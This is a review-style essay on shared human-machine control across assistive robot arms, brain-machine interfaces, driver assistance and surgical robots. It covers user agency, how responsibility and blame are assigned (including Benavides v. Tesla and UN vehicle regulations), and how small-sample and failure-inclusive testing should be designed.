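*How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction*, by Kim, Knudsen and colleagues, describes a small pilot study with people who had spinal cord injuries. For three weeks, one group controlled a wheelchair-mounted arm manually and the other used an autonomous mode. Collier and colleagues report that the autonomous mode took significantly less effort, but that average satisfaction at the end was higher with manual control. Each group used only one mode, so the ratings do not show which mode people would choose after trying both.

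Rudigkeit and Gebhard (2020), in *AMiCUS 2.0*, point out that an autonomous robot arm can perform only the actions its designers provided, so its user cannot explore or experiment. Someone who rejects automation may therefore want to do more things, not just feel more responsible for the same ones.

Collier and colleagues also cite a study of robot-assisted feeding in which people with mobility impairments tended to prefer modes that took more effort but gave them more control. In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* (Gopinath, Jain and Argall, 2016), 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, adjusted how a robot arm helped them. All 17 settled on a setting, but according to Collier and colleagues, they did not choose the one that performed best, even after trying it.

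Direct control is also more practical than it sounds. In Grice and Kemp (2019), *In-home and remote use of robotic body surrogates*, 15 people with very little arm movement operated a two-armed robot through a web browser, many of them from home. The robot handled only low-level operations, such as closing its gripper by touch. Twelve of them completed a simulated self-care task, and the participants agreed that the system was easy to use. The study did not offer a more automated version, so it does not show whether they would have refused one.

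### Three levels of automation in a kitchen

*Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues, 2026) compared three levels of autonomy. Thirty healthy adults worked in pairs in a simulated kitchen, where each controlled a robot and had to get the right food and drink to the table within ten minutes. They controlled the robots with an eye tracker and EEG, and clenched their jaws to cancel a wrong choice.

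| | Assisted teleoperation | Shared autonomy | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user does | Drives the robot by gaze, picks objects by gaze and actions by EEG | Picks destinations and objects by gaze, and actions by EEG | Picks a meal and a drink by EEG |
| Pairs that succeeded | 2 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Average time to finish | 8 minutes | 7 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| Average time spent giving commands | 250 seconds | 143 seconds | 17 seconds |

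Participants generally preferred full automation and rated it significantly less demanding and easier to use than the other two modes. This supports the view that results matter most, at least for healthy people whose task is to fetch pasta. Some participants still wanted more feedback and a way to step in.

Douglas and colleagues say that their middle level of automation preserved the sense of agency, but the evidence for this is thin. The level of automation had a barely significant effect on positive feelings of control (p = 0.046) and none on feelings of helplessness. No two levels differed significantly, although the middle level's advantage over full automation was close to significant (p = 0.065).

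At the middle level, the user chooses what to do and the robot then does it alone, so this is also not shared control in the strict sense. Its slightly higher success rate may be due to the eye tracker, since full automation relied entirely on an EEG decoder that was right only 59% of the time when choosing between two options. A fully automated version that let people choose their meal by looking at it might have done best on every measure.

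Douglas and colleagues argue that people with severe impairments may care more about keeping control than their healthy participants did. The studies by Kim and others make this plausible, but the kitchen experiment cannot test it.

### Steering wheels and surgical boundaries

In the overtaking study by George and colleagues, drivers complained about steering forces, which fits the idea that the sense of control weakens mainly when driver and machine disagree. But drivers in the parked-car test still preferred haptic sharing, so an annoying force can be better than no help.

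The timing of help matters too. Davis, Abbott and Stuart (2025), in *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses*, cite a braking experiment in which drivers performed better with slightly delayed help and felt about as much in control as they did without it.

Surgeons meet a much stronger force at a robot's boundary, but they know roughly where to expect it. The comparator model would therefore predict that surgeons lose little sense of control, but lose more if registration has put the boundary in the wrong place. The spread of knee robots does not show whether surgeons feel this way, because it depends on hospitals' purchasing decisions as well as surgeons' preferences.

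### Hiding help or showing it

Users who do not know that software is overriding them cannot correct it when it is wrong. They may also overestimate their own skill, which is especially harmful in training. These are reasons for designers not to hide the machine's help, even if people feel most in control when they do not notice it. Abbink and colleagues' first axiom requires that people perceive directly what the machine is doing.

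Davis and colleagues tested whether people can feel a robot's help and still feel in control. Twenty participants, none with a limb difference, used a shoulder harness to close a simulated prosthetic gripper around a falling object. The robot helped by closing the gripper further, from 0 to 600 milliseconds after the object began to slip, and participants felt this through the harness cable. They felt more in control when the robot's delay was close to their own reaction time, and they still stopped the object sooner than without help. This was true even when they knew the robot was helping.

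However, the simulated object could fall at half a metre per second, so each extra tenth of a second of waiting could let it slip another 5 centimetres. That may be acceptable for a plastic cup but not for a pan of hot oil.

Another option is to show people how the robot plans to help before it acts. In Brooks and Szafir (2020), *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control*, 27 apparently able-bodied people used a game controller to grasp objects with a robot arm while wearing a headset that could overlay graphics on their view of the table. One group saw nothing about the robot's plans. A second saw a sphere around the object the software predicted they wanted, and a third saw both the sphere and the robot's planned path.

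| Shown in advance | Share of the movement with no input from the user | Predictability (1 to 5) | Usability (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33% | 2.2 | 63 |
| Goal | 39% | 2.3 | 65 |
| Goal and path | 58% | 3.2 | 77 |

Showing people only the robot's goal made no significant difference. People who also saw its path let the robot act on its own for much longer and found it more predictable, though the difference in usability was not significant. An arm may have to move away from a cup to reach it from a better angle, and a sphere marking the cup as the goal does not show why.

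According to the comparator model, showing the path should also protect the sense of agency, because users can then include the robot's contribution in their own prediction. Brooks and Szafir did not measure this effect or test whether people caught more of the robot's wrong guesses. Someone who has stopped giving commands may be slower to object. Even so, showing the path is a better aim than hiding the help, because it gives users a chance to object before the arm moves.

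### Consent when a device feels like part of the body

Some users of brain implants stop experiencing the device as a tool. *Consent in flux* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) describes a woman who at first said she moved the robotic arm, and later said "I moved my arm". It also discusses Patient R, whose implant warned her of epileptic seizures. When she had to have it removed, she felt she had lost part of herself.

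Participants in implant trials often agree in advance to have the device removed when the study ends. Zhao and Lin argue that this consent can be valid when given and still not settle whether the device should be removed, because nobody can know beforehand what living with it will be like. If the implant becomes part of how a person acts, removing it takes away something that did not exist when they signed and may cause harm they could not have weighed.

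One objection is that serious illness and many ordinary treatments also change people. Zhao and Lin reply that their argument applies only where the person has also come to depend on the implant and to experience it as their own. Another objection is that people can bind their future selves, as with advance instructions about medical care. But doctors do not normally enforce such instructions against a competent patient who has changed their mind. Zhao and Lin therefore want researchers to ask for consent again at intervals, and to let people leave a study without having the implant removed.

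The argument is about removing implants, not everyday consent to assistance, and it rests on a few interviews and cases. Patient R's device did not share control of any movement. Keeping an implant can also be dangerous, and Downey's first participant had hers removed for medical reasons.

Assistance could still complicate the user's decision about whether to keep the implant. If the software's help feels like the user's own action, the user may credit the implant with skill that comes from the robot. The same robot might work nearly as well with an eye tracker, which needs no surgery. Regular sessions with the assistance switched off would show users how much the implant contributes before they decide.

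## Who is responsible for an action both produced

People who take credit for a robot's skill may also have to take the blame for its mistakes. Suppose a man reaches for a mug with a brain-controlled arm, the software steers the hand into a teapot, and hot tea burns his carer. He wanted the arm to move, but the software largely chose where it went. Responsibility is similarly hard to assign when a driver and a steering motor turn the wheel together, or when a surgeon cuts as far as a boundary that is in the wrong place.

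One answer is to hold the person responsible if they could have intervened, because they were there, they chose to use the machine, and the rule gives them a reason to pay attention. But a person may be allowed to override a machine and still be unable to do so. In the Michigan emergency-steering experiment, drivers were free to resist a faulty swerve, yet seven of the eight with the stiffer motor crashed.

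Another answer is to hold the designer responsible. The designer decides how stiff the motor is and when the software takes over, and can correct a bad decision in every machine at once. But designers don't fully control how people use their products. If they had to pay for every accident, some might withdraw assistance that prevents more harm than it causes.

One compromise is to divide responsibility in proportion to control. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) argues that a driver's responsibility should match their ability to control the car, including having enough time to act. The result depends on when we measure control. A driver who could do nothing during a swerve may have had plenty of control a minute earlier, when deciding to pick up a phone. Unlike shares of damages, moral blame doesn't have to add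 up to 100%, so a careless driver and a careless designer could each deserve a great deal of it.

### Blame and the nearest human

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that blame for a system's failure tends to fall on the nearest human. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

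One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room did not directly display a crucial water level, and the reading the operators relied on was misleading.

In the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Two pilots then pushed their controls in opposite directions, and neither could feel what the other was doing. Airbus knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but American headlines focused on the pilots.

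Elish adds that certification can make this outcome more likely. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed.

The operators in these cases made serious mistakes, as Elish accepts, and a few well-known accidents can't show how common the pattern is. Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine, which gave patients massive overdoses. The press blamed the computer, partly because investigators had already spent months on the case. Elish's argument is about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability.

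Beckers and colleagues tested those perceptions by having 250 participants each read one of five stories about a partially automated car that drove well for a long time, suddenly asked its driver to take over, and crashed. Depending on the story, the driver had been watching the road, using the entertainment system or daydreaming. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how responsible the driver, the car and the manufacturer were.

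Participants recognised that distracted drivers were less able to take over, but they did not shift blame to anyone else. On average, they blamed the manufacturer about 56 points less than the driver, and the car about 65 points less. They blamed distracted drivers about 10 points more than attentive ones, with no significant difference between drivers who had chosen to look at a screen and those whose minds had wandered.

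Many participants reasoned that the driver had agreed to supervise the car. This reasoning is fair for a driver who decides to read the news, but weaker for one who daydreams, because long supervision encourages daydreaming. Four-fifths of the participants rarely or never drove such cars, and the researchers did not tell them how hard supervision is. In every story the car handed over control, so the study does not show whom people would blame if the driver and car had been steering together.

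### Supervised and eyes-off driving

UN vehicle regulations determine what carmakers may sell in the countries that apply them, while national law determines who pays for a crash or faces prosecution. The regulations still matter to courts because they define what the driver and the car are each supposed to do.

Under Regulation 171, which covers driver control assistance, the driver is always responsible, even when the car starts a manoeuvre by itself. UNECE accepts that such a car may not comply with every country's traffic rules, and relies on the driver's involvement to make up for this.

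UNECE also recognises that drivers supervise less closely as systems improve. Carmakers therefore have to monitor the driver's hands, eyes or both, and the car must eventually stop if the driver ignores its warnings. But according to the regulation, monitoring cannot directly detect whether the driver's mind is wandering. Carmakers must also provide educational material, though nobody can guarantee that drivers understand it.

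Recent amendments give the car more to do without changing who is responsible. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) summarises an April proposal to let cars travel at up to 130 km/h on motorway-like roads without asking the driver to hold the wheel. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that when a UN working party agreed another set of draft amendments, Norway's representative warned that more hands-off driving and car-initiated manoeuvres might bring assistance too close to automated driving.

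Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, a form of eyes-off driving. UNECE describes the activated system as being "in primary control of the vehicle". Once Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is fully in force, the person in the driving seat will generally be immune from prosecution for how an authorised car drives itself.

In June 2026, UN delegates adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. An active system performs all the driving, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) formally notified governments of the new regulation, which will not bind those that object in time.

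Cars approved under Regulation 157 carry a recorder that logs events such as activation, takeover requests and driver overrides. It is mainly meant to monitor safety and identify when the automation was in control, and GlobalAutoRegs notes that liability is only a possible secondary use. Carmakers that want Britain to list a car as self-driving must explain how to download the data and how long the car keeps it, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*. A record of who was in control suits traded control but is much less useful when driver and car were both steering.

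### *Benavides v. Tesla*

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot along a rural road in Key Largo, Florida. He pressed the accelerator, which overrode the system's 45 mph limit and took the car to 62 mph, while Autopilot kept steering. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo, killing Benavides Leon and severely injuring Angulo.

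The US District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out evidence for both sides. McGee accepted that it was his job to watch for stop signs, and in the last five seconds he was in a better position than Tesla to avoid the crash. On the other hand, Tesla's manual restricted automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads, but the car let him use it elsewhere. Autopilot had also locked him out for inattention 23 times in three months, and he often got it back by pulling over, shifting into park and setting off again.

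An engineer testifying for the victims argued that locking McGee out for a week each time would have prevented the crash. Tesla replied that nobody could know this, and other drivers had run the same stop sign without Autopilot. Tesla has since introduced a week-long suspension.

Tesla had won two earlier Autopilot trials in California, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Finds Evidence That Tesla, Musk Knew About Autopilot Defect* (2023), but in August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share of the compensation was more than $42 million, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, so most of the total was meant to punish Tesla rather than to reflect its share of responsibility for the crash.

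Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla has appealed, and argued in November that McGee's recklessness, not a defect, caused the crash (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026). The victims' side replies that Tesla had misled him about Autopilot's safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). Business groups also want the verdict overturned because they object to making carmakers liable for leaving out safety features that are not standard in the industry (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc*, 2026).

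The crash data did not settle who was to blame. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the car sent Tesla a record of the collision almost immediately, but Tesla later said it did not have the record. After a hacker working with the victims' lawyers recovered it from the car's computer, Tesla found that it had been on the company's servers all along. Judge Bloom found insufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld it on purpose.

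The record showed that the car had detected the parked vehicle from about 170 feet away and a pedestrian from about 116 feet. A car at 62 mph covers those distances in 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. The victims' lawyers stressed that the car gave no warning, while Tesla argued that an attentive driver would have had time to react. A warning at 170 feet might have come too late for McGee, since drivers in van Dintel's simulator took about two seconds to respond to a warning. But a driver watching the road could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away.

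### Surgeon, hospital and maker

The surgeon remains in charge of an operation however autonomous the surgical robot is, and US regulators do not treat the robot as responsible for the part it performs. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used the same route, 510(k) clearance, for both Mako's hand-guided arm and the autonomous ROBODOC. This route requires the maker to show that its robot is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market.

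An injured patient may have claims against several parties, since all of them could have contributed to the same cut. Suppose a robot enforces a boundary in the wrong place because of poor registration. The surgeon may have been negligent in touching the wrong points on the bone. The maker may be liable if the software accepted an obviously bad match without a warning, and the hospital if it failed to maintain the tracking camera.

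Disputes over responsibility can also involve training. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical*, a patient had serious complications after a surgeon removed his prostate with a da Vinci robot. It was the surgeon's first such operation without an experienced colleague supervising. A jury cleared Intuitive, the robot's manufacturer, but in 2017 Washington State's Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the judge had not told jurors that the company had a duty to warn the hospital as well as the surgeon. Hospitals decide who may use a robot, and the FDA leaves training to hospitals, doctors and manufacturers.

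### Movements the user did not intend

Companies need the FDA's permission to test an experimental brain implant in people. The agency's 2021 guidance on implants for people with paralysis or amputation covers laboratory testing and the design of clinical trials. In China, regulators approved an implant called NEO for clinical use in March 2026. Zhao and Lin describe this as the world's first approval of its kind and say it followed trials in which people with tetraplegia controlled robotic limbs. In such reviews, regulators assess whether a device is safe and effective enough to use, but they don't decide who should be held responsible for a particular movement.

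In the United States, strict review can make a medical device's maker harder to sue. Under the Supreme Court's 2008 decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic*, patients generally cannot use state law to challenge the design or warnings of a device that has passed premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. They can still sue if the company broke federal requirements. Surgical robots cleared through 510(k) mostly lack this protection. If a permanent brain implant goes through premarket approval, its user may therefore have fewer claims against the maker than a patient injured by a surgical robot.

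The Model Penal Code, which has influenced criminal law in many US states, defines an act as a bodily movement. Zhao and Lin cite Steinert and other scholars, who point out that someone can use a brain–machine interface without moving a muscle. Under a literal reading of the code, a paralysed person who deliberately used one to make a robot arm hit someone would not have acted. It seems more sensible to treat sending the command as the act.

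If the software misreads a command, the user did not intend the movement but may still have been careless. A user who knows that the decoder misreads three commands in ten takes a risk by moving the arm near boiling water. Courts reason similarly about drivers who know they are prone to seizures, drive anyway and cause a crash during one. But a user who has no other way to get a drink has less choice than most drivers, and may not know how the decoder fails.

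Responsibility can also vary within a single movement. When the Pittsburgh arm is close to an object, the user barely affects the hand's position but still decides when it closes. It would be unreasonable to blame the user for where the hand went at that point, but perhaps reasonable to blame them for closing it on the wrong object. Responsibility is even harder to assign in systems that respond to error-related potentials, because users produce those brain signals involuntarily.

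### Authority, records and training

| | Does responsibility match authority? | Is there a record of who did what? | Does the person have training for the role? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised driving | Often not, since the driver answers even for manoeuvres the car starts | Carmakers may hold detailed data, but victims can struggle to get it | Carmakers provide information, but drivers may not read it |
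| Eyes-off driving | More closely, if the law protects the driver while the car is in control | A recorder logs when the automation was in control | Drivers mainly need to know how and when to take over |
| Surgery | Fairly well for the surgeon's own movements, less well for a misplaced boundary | It depends on what the robot and hospital store | Surgeons have extensive training, but experience with the robot varies |
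| Brain–machine interfaces | Poorly when the software controls most of the movement | Research systems can store brain signals and commands | Trial participants practise with researchers, but their signals can change |
| Learning | Fairly well if the instructor or therapist sets the amount of help | Training devices can record forces and errors | The learner does not, so the instructor has to prevent dangerous mistakes |

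Surgeons come closest to having the training their responsibility requires. Supervising drivers have a harder job, because they must catch rare mistakes within seconds, usually without having practised, and are held responsible for the result.

### Reconstructing a blended action

With haptic steering, sensors can measure the torque on the wheel, which gives investigators some idea of how hard the driver was pushing. When a system instead mixes the two inputs, the final command may not show what the driver and the machine each did.

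| Driver's command | Computer's command | Driver's share | Resulting command | What would have happened with one side in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° left | 4° left | 25% | 5.5° left | The driver would have missed the obstacle; the computer would have hit it |
| 4° left | 10° left | 75% | 5.5° left | The computer would have missed it; the driver would have hit it |
| 10° left | 10° right | 50% | Straight ahead | Either would have missed it |

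The car crashes in every row. A log of the final command would look identical in the first two, although the driver made the mistake in one and the computer in the other. In the third, the driver and computer each chose a safe path, but the mixing rule combined the two into a path that caused a crash. That fault lies with whoever designed the rule, so splitting the blame equally between driver and computer because each had half the control would be wrong.

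To tell these cases apart, investigators need synchronized records of the driver's command before mixing, the computer's command, the weight given to each and the final command. They also need to know what the computer had detected and what it showed the driver. For haptic steering, the log should include the torque from the driver and from the computer, the wheel's angle and the computer's target angle.

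A surgical robot would need to store the registration, the boundary, the surgeon's force and the tool's position. For a brain-controlled arm, the log should keep the original brain signals as well as the decoded command, so that experts can check the decoder. Even those records would not prove what the user intended, and storing brain signals raises privacy concerns.

Investigators could then recalculate the movement with one side's input removed. The result would still be uncertain, because people respond to the machine as they act. A driver who steered only 4 degrees may have relaxed when they felt the car begin to turn, and might have steered 10 degrees without help.

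An injured person also needs access to the records. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, lets courts order companies to disclose relevant evidence. If a company doesn't comply, the court can presume its product was defective.

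## How each field tests shared control and what carries over

Investigators can use a detailed log to work out who did what in one crash, but researchers need many cases to judge whether a design is safe. The fields differ in how they can gather those cases. Engineers can run as many simulated car crashes as they need, but surgeons cannot make a robot fail inside a patient as a test. Very few people have brain implants, so researchers have few users to study.

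| Field | Usual evidence | Usual measures | What the measures leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Simulators, test tracks and crash records | Lane position, workload, crashes per mile | Real danger in the simulator; who was steering in the crash records |
| Surgery | Randomised trials and registries | Alignment, recovery, repeat operations | How surgeon and robot worked together during the cut |
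| Brain–machine interfaces | Repeated trials in a few people | Success rate and time | How many others could use the device, and for what |
| Learning | Retention tests | Performance without help | Whether the skill survives a change of task |

In a simulator, researchers can repeat the same failure for every driver, but the drivers know they can't get hurt. The usual measures can also miss changes in how people drive. René van Paassen, a Delft engineer who contributed to the conference tutorial *Honest Evaluations of Shared Human-Machine Control Systems* (Gibo, 2016), warns that average error is often an insensitive measure. Two drivers may stay equally close to the lane centre even though one corrects early and gently and the other late and sharply. Van Paassen prefers to estimate how each person responds to what they see and feel, and to look for changes in that response.

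Crash records involve real danger but are hard to compare. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared about 50 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless taxis with human driving in the same four cities. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. Companies have to report minor scrapes that an ordinary driver would not report to the police. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, the researchers had to judge which crashes to count because of this, and only 22% of 736 qualified. They could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because other companies do not have to disclose their driverless mileage.

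These taxis do not share control with a person. To study lane-keeping assistance, which does, researchers would also need to know when the system was on and what the driver was doing with the wheel.

A fall in total crashes can also hide new dangers. Erwin Boer, another contributor to Gibo's tutorial, gives an invented example in which automation cuts the combined number of three types of crash from 255 to 205. Rear-end collisions fall by nearly half, but crashes at complicated junctions rise from 110 to 120, and the automation's limitations cause 65 of those. An attentive driver who rarely ran into the car ahead might be worse off with the system, although society would be safer overall.

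Surgical trials measure outcomes that matter to patients, and Abbink and colleagues want researchers to prioritize these over accuracy. But even a large trial can be too small to detect differences in rare harms. RACER-Knee found equal numbers of serious adverse events, but this result is still compatible with a true difference of about 6 percentage points in either direction. Laboratory tests could show how often surgeons disagree with a boundary, which trials and registries seldom show. However, Abbink and colleagues warn that tests using laypeople or virtual simulators may give different results from tests of surgeons doing their normal work.

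Researchers testing a brain–machine interface usually tell the participant which object to pick up, because otherwise they could not score the attempt. The success rate therefore measures how well that person can use that decoder on request, but for Abbink and colleagues the ultimate aim is for users to do what they want when they want. In 2018 they had found no brain–machine interface that anyone had tested at or beyond the limits of its task.

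Retention tests suit training devices well, but learners often take them in the same simulator and on the same task they trained on. Abbink and colleagues cite the psychologists Schmidt and Bjork, who argue that training should prepare people for new circumstances as well as for the long term. A trainee who can still guide a ring along a virtual wire a month later may pull too hard on real tissue. A transfer test, on a task the trainee has not practised, is needed to detect this.

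### What a small sample can show

A test in which nothing goes wrong may prove very little. If each person has the same chance p of failing, the chance that n people all succeed is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| People tested, with no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
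|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |

For larger samples, the limit is close to 3 divided by n. The same formula works when n counts miles instead of people. To show with 95% confidence that a car kills fewer than one person per 100 million miles, its maker would need to test it for about 300 million miles without a death.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, use the 2013 rate for American human drivers, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and get a requirement of 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12 and a half years to cover that distance. This assumes that no one dies. A single death would raise the requirement in the simpler example from 300 million miles to about 470 million. To estimate a death rate near the human one to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would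 take about 400 years.

Safety is harder to measure in safer cars because they crash less often. Injury rates are easier to measure than death rates because injuries are more common. At the 2013 rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that a car was no worse than human drivers at avoiding injuries.

Waymo has reached distances on this scale. In September 2026 it claimed 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers, over 271 million miles according to an Electrek report quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). Whether those miles count as free of deaths depends on whether the count includes every death in a crash involving Waymo or only deaths that Waymo caused. The first count would include a death in September 2025 described in *Data*, a report on Tucson.com,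 but the second might not. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit them and drove off.

Researchers who work with few participants often collect many trials from each. This helps less than it seems to, because trials by the same person resemble one another. If n people do m trials each, and r is the correlation between trials by the same person, the trials are worth roughly this many independent ones:

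n × m / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Suppose three people each use a robot arm 100 times without a failure. If the correlation between trials by the same person is 0.2, the 300 trials are worth about 14 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate for other users is about 19% instead of 1%. The 300 trials are still good evidence about those three people.

Comparing two designs takes even more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting that shared control cuts failures from 50% to 25%, researchers need nearly 60 people per group. If failures fall from 10% to 5%, they need about 435 per group. Most of the driving experiments on failures had fewer than 20 people per condition, so they could detect only very large differences.

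### Testing only where the machine works

Larger samples do not help if the test is too easy for the machine. Abbink and colleagues complain that researchers tested shared control only in situations they had designed it to handle. They also point out that researchers usually compared it with manual control.

A lane-keeping system will look good on a simulated road where the software always knows exactly where the lane is. Comparing it only with manual control leaves out the main alternative, full automation, which might have steered even better.

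Abbink and colleagues note that when full automation is included in the comparison, it will often beat every other design, including shared control, on speed and accuracy, except with expert users. This is especially likely if the task is trivial.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose software averages the user's aim with the machine's, the user's error is typically 10 millimetres, the machine's is 1 millimetre, and the two errors are unrelated. The user's share that gives the smallest average squared error is

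machine's squared error / (user's squared error + machine's squared error) = 1 / (100 + 1)

or about 1%. A designer who cared only about accuracy would therefore take away nearly all of the user's control.

Now suppose that in one trial out of 20 the machine aims at the wrong object, 100 millimetres to one side or the other. Its average squared error rises from 1 to about 501, and the best fixed share for the user rises to 501/601, or 83%. The person and the software are the same in both cases, so the designer's conclusion depends entirely on whether the test included the machine's occasional mistakes.

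Even a test with such mistakes would miss some of what people want. A user may want to take a roundabout path, change their mind halfway or push the object over, but a score based only on how quickly and directly the hand reached its target would count any of these as an error.

### A fair test

For a fair comparison, engineers should build one controller and use it in every design. In a driving study, one group would drive manually, another would share the wheel with the controller, and a third would hand over the steering and take it back when necessary. The controller should also drive the same route alone, to show what the human adds or takes away. All the groups need enough practice to know their system, and the researchers should choose the main measure before they see any results.

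In home tests of the Cybathlon robot, the user found the work less mentally demanding when the robot walked to the object by itself, but Scheidemann and colleagues report that he did different tasks in the two modes. He poured water and plugged in his wheelchair under manual control, and fetched drinks or switched off lights with the robot's help. The tasks could explain some of the difference in mental demand.

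The first part of the test should stay within the machine's design limits and measure effort as well as performance, and the second should go beyond those limits. Boer lists ten kinds of trouble for a car, including losing the lane marking, missing a motorcycle, following an old painted line, having its steering motor lock, and braking for a pedestrian who is walking the other way. Boer considers every situation in which people could or would use a system relevant, whatever its maker intended.

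Researchers can surprise each person only once, so they have to compare different groups' responses to the first failure, and a good test therefore needs many participants. Boer also suggests paying participants according to their performance, so that a mistake in a simulator costs them money.

Not every failure matters equally. Boer wants researchers to consider how often each one happens and how much harm it does. With the chance that the person fails to recover, this gives

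expected harm = how often it happens × share of people who fail to recover × harm each time

Suppose a car brakes for a harmless reflection 50 times per million kilometres, and one driver in 1,000 fails to cope and crashes. The car also loses the lane in a bend 5 times per million kilometres, and one driver in 10 fails to cope and crashes. Over that distance, reflections cause 0.05 crashes and lost lanes cause 0.5, so the rarer fault causes ten times as many crashes. An experiment can measure the share of drivers who fail to cope, but the frequency of each fault has to be measured in cars on real roads, because nobody can keep people in a laboratory long enough for faults to occur at a realistic rate.

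In the last part, everyone does the task without assistance, once straight away and again some weeks later. This would test Abbink's expectation that drivers who share control keep more skill than those who hand it over.

Other fields would have to adapt the test, but researchers in surgery and brain–machine interfaces could do this without putting anyone at risk. Surgeons could cut artificial bone after researchers had secretly moved the cutting boundary by 3 millimetres. Users of a brain-controlled arm could try to push aside an object that the software predicts they will grasp, or lose the assistance mid-reach.

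### The 2018 framework of task levels and skill

To use a common test, the fields need a common way to describe what they are testing. Abbink and colleagues proposed one in 2018 that combines the four levels of a task (strategic, tactical, operational and execution) with three kinds of behaviour identified by the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen.

Skill-based behaviour is fast and automatic, such as following a bend. Rule-based behaviour applies a learned response to a familiar sign, such as braking when a warning light comes on. Knowledge-based behaviour is slow reasoning about something unfamiliar, such as working out why the car has slowed on an empty road. Beginners tend to reason through a task at first and do it automatically with practice.

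Each kind of behaviour can occur at each level, for the person and in principle for the machine. An experienced driver may choose a familiar route without thinking, while a novice has to think about how to hold the lane. The designer can therefore work out what information the person and the machine need to exchange at each level. A force on the hand suits skilled behaviour because the person can respond without interpreting it, but explaining why the machine proposes a different route takes words or a map.

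A person and a machine can share control within one level, as on a steering wheel, or between levels, when both pass goals down to the interface, which merges them.

The framework is useful for finding gaps in a design. For example, a car that pushes on the wheel to prevent a lane change communicates at the operational level about a tactical decision, and the driver may feel the force without knowing the reason. But the framework does not specify how strong the force should be or when the driver should be able to override it. Cimolino and Graham object that it offers little insight into how design choices affect the experience of using a system. It also gives the machine the same capacity as a person to learn at every level, which Abbink and colleagues themselves called "a utopia for now".

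### Four dimensions from 55 systems

Cimolino and Graham collected 55 existing machines from six fields: games, driving, creative work, mobility aids, remotely operated robots and surgery. They then looked for the differences that mattered most to users and settled on four dimensions.

- **Role:** whether the machine supports the person's task, takes on tasks that the person delegates, has tasks that the person can take over, allows both kinds of exchange, or has separate tasks of its own.
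- **Supervision:** whether the person corrects the machine, the machine corrects the person, both do or neither does.
- **Influence:** whether the machine responds to the person's commands (interpreted), the person responds to the machine's (guided), both respond (codependent) or neither does (independent).
- **Mediation:** whether the system combines the two commands or selects one of them.

The table places one system from each field in both schemes. Cimolino and Graham classified three of these systems on their own dimensions. Their survey had no brain–machine interfaces, so the Pittsburgh arm is classified here using their definitions. The second column likewise uses the definitions from the 2018 framework. PossessedHand, a device for beginners on the koto (a Japanese stringed instrument), uses 14 electrodes on the forearm to make the player's muscles move the fingers.

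| System | Task level and behaviour | Role | Supervision | Influence | Mediation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo's Lane Keeping Aid | Operational, skill-based | Supportive | Mutual | Codependent | Combined |
| Acrobot, for knee surgery | Operational, skill-based | Supportive | By the machine | Guided | Combined |
| Pittsburgh brain-controlled arm | Operational near the object; the user makes the tactical choice of object | Supportive | By the person | Interpreted | Combined |
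| PossessedHand | Execution, for a learner who does not yet have the skill | Supportive | By neither | Guided | Combined |

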